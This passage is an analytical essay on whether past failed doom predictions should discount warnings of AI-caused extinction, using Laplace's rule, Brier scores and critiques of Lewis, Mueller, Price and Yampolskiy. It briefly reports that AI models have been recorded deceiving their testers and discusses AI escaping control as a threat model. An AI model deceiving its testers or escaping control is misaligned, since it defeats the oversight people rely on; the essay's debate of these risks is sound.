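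The table applies Laplace's rule to three sets of cases. The accurate warnings were about CFCs, global warming, a nuclear arms race, the First World War and a pandemic. The false reassurances were about cigarettes, leaded petrol, asbestos, opioid painkillers and the space shuttle.

| Cases counted | Serious harm | No such harm | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten failed warnings | 0 | 10 | 8% |
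| Ten failed and five accurate warnings | 5 | 10 | 35% |
| The same 15, plus five false reassurances | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Neither the 8% nor the 50% is an estimate of extinction risk, because none of these harms came close to killing everyone. Choosing different cases could also produce almost any percentage.

Even deciding which predictions failed is difficult. In 2019, one pundit warned that a new pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But that total includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. The pundit was roughly right, and the pandemic began within a year of the warning.

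The Dossier treats Bill McKibben, who signed the AI extinction statement in 2023, as a discredited climate doomsayer, although he was right about the warming. The millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, could count as either a false alarm or a real danger that was averted. Programmers spent years fixing it, but many small businesses that had done nothing also had little trouble in January 2000.

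A fair sample requires collecting the cases before checking how they turned out. The European Environment Agency came closer to this than most in its 2013 report on 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment. It judged that governments had regulated something harmless in only four of them. The others included real dangers and questions that were still open. This casts doubt on the view that most alarms are false, but the report excluded alarms that had not led to regulation, so it can't be used to estimate how often predictions of doom fail.

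Past cases also need to resemble AI in ways that matter. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, which is far less serious than human extinction, yet people sometimes say that every new technology, even the railway, once seemed like the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists checked and overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, but AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

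Warnings about nuclear weapons are a closer match to AI warnings, since some came from people who built the weapons and other experts disagreed. But the outcome is still open, because the weapons still exist. Lewis writes that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, although it never came, which implies that a warning can be right about a danger even if the disaster doesn't happen. Mueller has a similar difficulty, because he endorses a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint prevented a disaster, the people who urged it were not simply wrong.

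### Can a 10% forecast be wrong?

Mueller finds today's alarmists "more cagey" than Morgenthau, who said that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. Mueller writes that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can claim they were "90 percent right".

Forecasters have a standard way to check such claims, the Brier score. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability someone gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

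| Forecast of extinction | Score if humanity survives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

If humanity survives, that will count slightly against the person who said 10%, because her score will be 0.01 worse than the sceptic's. But even if the true risk were exactly 10%, the sceptic would have a 90% chance of scoring better, so a single forecast can't show who judged the risk better.

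A larger set of forecasts could help show whether her probabilities or the sceptic's were more accurate. Suppose she also gave 10% to each of 50 events that people would survive, such as particular kinds of AI accident, and the sceptic gave each 0.1%. The chance of none of them happening would be 95% on the sceptic's figures and 0.5% on hers. The events would have to be fairly independent, or one mistake could spoil all 50 forecasts. Mueller's complaint is fair when someone offers only the final forecast and nothing that people could check sooner, but it is not a good reason to avoid giving probabilities, since a person who is unsure should not pretend to be as certain as Morgenthau.

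Sceptics make risky forecasts too. Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea outright, though he thought some of what Coxon said was true. Marcus's forecast will very likely prove more accurate than Coxon's, but that will be only weak evidence about how large the risk was. Marcus had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast about AI and mathematics that came true the following year. That mistake is little reason to think he is wrong about extinction. Giving it more weight would mean accepting the argument that Lewis uses against the people giving the warnings.

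### How many false alarms are too many?

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price draws on cases such as hospital emergency departments, which examine many people with chest pain who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If Price is right, a long run of false alarms may be a sign of sensible caution, as it is with smoke detectors.

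Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit for the risk from AI. No list of failed warnings could justify an estimate that low, because under Laplace's rule it would have to contain about ten million of them.

Price considers the objection that his principle would let people block almost anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities are mostly guesswork, which weakens his answer. His principle is a better reason to investigate a warning than to adopt whatever remedy comes with it, as the forced sterilisations in India showed.

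### Are doubters like climate deniers?

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that denial of climate change dangerously delayed government action and that denial of AI risk could do the same. He compares AI researchers, who have careers and shares to protect, to the oil and tobacco companies that rejected evidence threatening their profits. He thinks AI may leave even less time to respond, and likens a sudden leap to superintelligence to the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week.

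The analogy with climate denial works fairly well for people who deny what existing AI systems do. Researchers have records of models deceiving their testers, just as climate scientists have temperature records. The analogy works badly for people who doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone, because they are rejecting an argument about machines that nobody has built rather than measurements. Yampolskiy largely concedes this. He calls doubt about future systems "skepticism" rather than denial, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such systems for safety.

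His appeal to a scientific consensus is also weak. He means a consensus among AI safety researchers, and he warns that most other AI researchers are not experts in safety. That is true, but safety researchers, like the staff of AI companies, may agree partly because of who chooses to join them. He also cites a 2009 panel of AI experts that was sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. If doubting the experts made someone a denier, the people giving the warnings in 2009 would have been deniers.

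### How much weight the record deserves

The record of failed predictions matters most to someone who knows nothing about AI except that people say it could kill everyone. Suppose she thinks that either 10% or 1% of famous doom warnings are true, and that the two figures are equally likely. She would give a new warning a 5.5% chance of being true. Ten independent failures are about 2.6 times as probable if the lower figure is right, so her estimate should fall to 3.5%. If the ten failed warnings concern only three separate dangers, and so count as three failures, it should fall only to 4.9%.

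It is reasonable to discount AI warnings slightly because past predictions failed, but this discount matters less as someone learns about AI itself. A doctor who has seen many patients with imaginary illnesses may doubt the next one at first, but should then give the examination much more weight than that doubt.

A warning that gives a near date deserves more doubt. Ehrlich, Tolba and Wadhams all expected disaster too soon, and Wadhams did so even though the Arctic ice was shrinking. The record therefore gives people more reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone by 2030 than to doubt that it ever could. The recent speed of AI progress weakens the doubt about 2030 only a little, because AI systems would also have to escape control and kill everyone by then.
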